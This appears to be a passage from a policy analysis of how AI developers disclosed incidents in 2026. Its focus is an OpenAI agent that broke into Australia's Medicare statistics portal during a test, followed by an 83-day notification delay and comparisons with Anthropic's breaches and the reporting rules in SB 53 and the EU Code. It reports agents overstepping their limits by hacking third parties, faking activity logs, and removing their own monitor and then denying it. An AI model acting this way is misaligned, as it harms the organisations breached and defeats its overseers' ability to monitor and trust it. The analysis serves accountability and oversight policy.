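On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine during an internal test. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, which the agency Services Australia runs.

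The agent had found a way to run commands on the portal's server through its public reporting page, without a password. It read parts of internal program files, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. These details come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the Australian government released on 23 November.

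The documents also show where the time went. The dates below are Australian, where it was already 19 June.

| Period | Length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | The breach went unrecorded until OpenAI's security team documented it, at the latest on 12 August |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI knew of the breach but had not told Services Australia |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | Services Australia knew, or had an unread email about it, but the prime minister's office did not |

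OpenAI's notice arrived 83 days after the breach, or 84 counting from the date in California. OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was necessary, since a false report about its own agent would have wasted the agency's time. But OpenAI could have sent a two-sentence warning in August and finished checking afterwards.

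Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the company's response "was not good enough" and that it should have told the affected parties much sooner, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said OpenAI had first wanted to understand more of the facts, and had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

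OpenAI sent that email at 2:42 am to a mailbox for security tips from the public. Nobody at Services Australia read it until the following afternoon, almost 36 hours later. Staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The mailbox was meant for vulnerability reports, but OpenAI was also reporting a break-in by its own agent, and a phone call to the agency's head of cybersecurity would have been much harder to miss. Kwon acknowledged that the company should use several channels.

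Services Australia had escalation problems too. It graded the incident as low impact, which was defensible given the data involved but didn't reflect how unusual the attacker was. Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident only on 19 September, after a ministerial adviser asked whether anyone had told the institute. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach five days later. He said investigators would also examine why government systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

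The documents reveal much more about the Australian government than about OpenAI. They show that OpenAI's security team knew by 12 August, but not which executives knew, who decided to wait or who approved the email. Kwon explained the delay without naming anyone responsible for it. OpenAI has not said whether its Safety and Security Committee heard about the breach before the Australian government did.

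In September, OpenAI said it would publish incidents within six business days if they were "ready for disclosure", and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. This is useful for the public, but the six-day limit would not have helped Services Australia in August, because OpenAI decides when an incident is ready.

### Searching old records

OpenAI found the Medicare breach by going back through its records. After the Hugging Face breach, it began a review of billions of past evaluation and training runs. By October it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have AI models search about 50 petabytes of data, and it had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents.

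Anthropic began its own search on 23 July. A week later, it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). One model, Mythos 5, had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth breach, from January. Until then, the earliest known case was from April, so the first round of the search either didn't go back to January or missed the breach.

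Anthropic disclosed three breaches seven days after starting its search, while OpenAI took at least 29 days to report one it had already documented. Those dates favour Anthropic, but OpenAI may have had many more runs and possible victims to check. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian committee that the company was not aware of any incidents involving Australian government websites. This is partly reassuring, though the January breach shows that a single search can miss incidents.

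Staff who search past logs can examine runs that no monitor examined at the time, and can use what they have learned since. Once they knew that agents left one another notes, for example, they could look for notes in runs from months before. They could also match records across many runs, or compare them with evidence from a victim. But a search can't recover activity that nobody logged, and logs may be wrong. Mission Local, describing METR's findings, reports that the agents in the Hugging Face breach faked parts of their activity logs.

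Searching old records can also cause a sudden jump in a company's incident count. Suppose the imaginary developer searches 26 weeks of records from a period when its monitor covered 30% of runs. Each week, 1.4 million runs went unexamined, about 14 of which were seriously unsafe. If the search finds 80% of those, it will add about 290 old incidents to a weekly report that normally shows about ten. An executive could easily think the agents had suddenly become much less safe. Staff should list each incident under both the week it happened and the week they found it.

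The search would also wrongly flag about 36,400 safe runs if it made errors as often as the live monitor. Five full-time reviewers would need about 30 weeks to read all the alerts. With the second automated check described earlier, they could finish in under two weeks but would miss about 30 of the real incidents. A backlog like this could explain why a company is slow to find a breach in its records, but not why OpenAI waited after 12 August, when staff had already picked out the Medicare case.

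If a reporting deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, a company that never searches its records may never face one. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting developers combine and anonymise some reports, so that governments get the information without punishing the companies that search most thoroughly. Combined, anonymised reports would suit a count of near misses, but they would be a poor substitute for telling a particular hospital or ministry that an agent had been inside its systems.

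### Whether the rules covered these cases

Most of the incidents that alarmed governments in 2026 seem to fall outside the American definition. New York's law was not yet in effect, so its column below shows only whether each incident would fit the law's wording. The last column applies an amendment to SB 53 that OpenAI proposed in August.

| Case | SB 53 and RAISE Act definition | EU Code | OpenAI's proposed wording |
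|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Probably not, but arguable | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | Yes |
| Medicare portal | No, on the public facts | Doubtful, given the low impact | Probably |
| Anthropic's four breaches | No, on the public facts | Depends how serious each was | Depends whether confidential information was at risk |

The Hugging Face breach caused no known death or injury, and its cost was far below the $1 billion in property damage that California's definition of catastrophic risk requires. The only provision that could still apply is the one on models that deceive their developers. Mission Local reported that on 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold".

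His conclusion may be right, but he spoke 16 days before METR and OpenAI published their findings. When Arnold and Llerena analysed the breach in July, the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Evidence that the agents faked logs makes it easier to argue that they deceived OpenAI.

SB 53 excludes deception only in a test designed to elicit that behaviour. ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, so the exclusion does not cover OpenAI's evaluation, although KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes it. It is harder to determine whether the breach demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena doubt it, because the harm fell so far short of mass injury. But the statute lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and models evading their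 developer's control, among the routes to catastrophe, and hundreds of agents had just done both on a small scale.

In the Medicare case, the agent bypassed Services Australia's controls, but no public evidence suggests that it deceived OpenAI. The case OpenAI disclosed in October, in which an agent removed its own monitor and denied doing so, fits the deception provision much better. OpenAI could still argue that this case did not materially increase catastrophic risk, because it graded the case below its most critical tiers.

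It is unclear which cybersecurity breaches the European five-day reporting deadline covers. The Code gives precedence to the AI Act's definitions, and the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches as such, judging by Standard Intelligence's summary. A company could argue that a breach counts only if it also seriously harmed property or violated fundamental rights. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) doesn't resolve this, because it deals with a separate duty for high-risk AI systems.

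If the Code covered the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's first report was due by 25 July, five days after it made the connection. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities, but the published account doesn't name them. The Medicare breach also raises the question of whether a European rule applies to harm in Australia.

Unreleased models create more gaps. SB 53 doesn't exempt them from incident reporting, and it requires companies to state whether an incident involved internal use. But it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a developer might claim that a model still in training and below that total isn't covered. Developers also don't have to publish a safety report until they deploy a model, so outsiders may not know that an internal model exists. In Europe,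 the Code covers a model's whole lifecycle, including the developer's own use. But the AI Act mainly regulates models that companies place on the EU market, so a company could argue that a research model it never sells there is outside the rules.

OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The proposed wording would cover conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This would be a substantial improvement, and the word "could" might bring in some failed attempts. But the wording would probably not cover agents taking over an abandoned wiki that contained nothing confidential, as OpenAI's agents did in the spring. OpenAI made the request when the legislative session was almost over, and California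 does not appear to have adopted it.

### Early notice or firmer facts

A company that reports early will sometimes be wrong. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face breach a day after making the connection, and METR and Redwood later found that it had got the agents' motive wrong. The mistake did Hugging Face little harm, because knowing whose agents had broken in and which credentials they had taken was more urgent than knowing their motive.

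Australian ministers named three other websites that the agent might have visited and said those visits appeared normal, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data in at least five government sites, including the Medicare portal. The account available in September was therefore also incomplete, despite the delay.

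Suppose a developer is 50% sure that its agent broke into an organisation's systems, and a mistaken warning would cost that organisation $20,000 in staff time. Sending the warning wastes $10,000 on average. If the break-in was real, a criminal who found the same flaw could do $1 million of damage while the developer waited to confirm it. Early notice is worthwhile if the chance of that is above 2%. If the developer is only 5% sure, the chance has to be above 38%, so it should check further before sending a warning. A company that sent hundreds of such weak warnings would also teach recipients to ignore later ones.

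Lawyers may still advise waiting, since a notice can become evidence in court. The European Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* cautions that it is unclear whether this will hold in practice. A company can limit the risk by separating what it knows from what it suspects.

A developer can reasonably delay telling the public for a short time if the victim and the authorities already know, because announcing a flaw before the victim has repaired it could invite other attackers. Arnold and Llerena similarly propose a simple first notice, with details to follow, when a full report would get in the way of containing the incident. In that first notice, the developer should tell the victim whose agent it was, when and how it got in, and whom to call.
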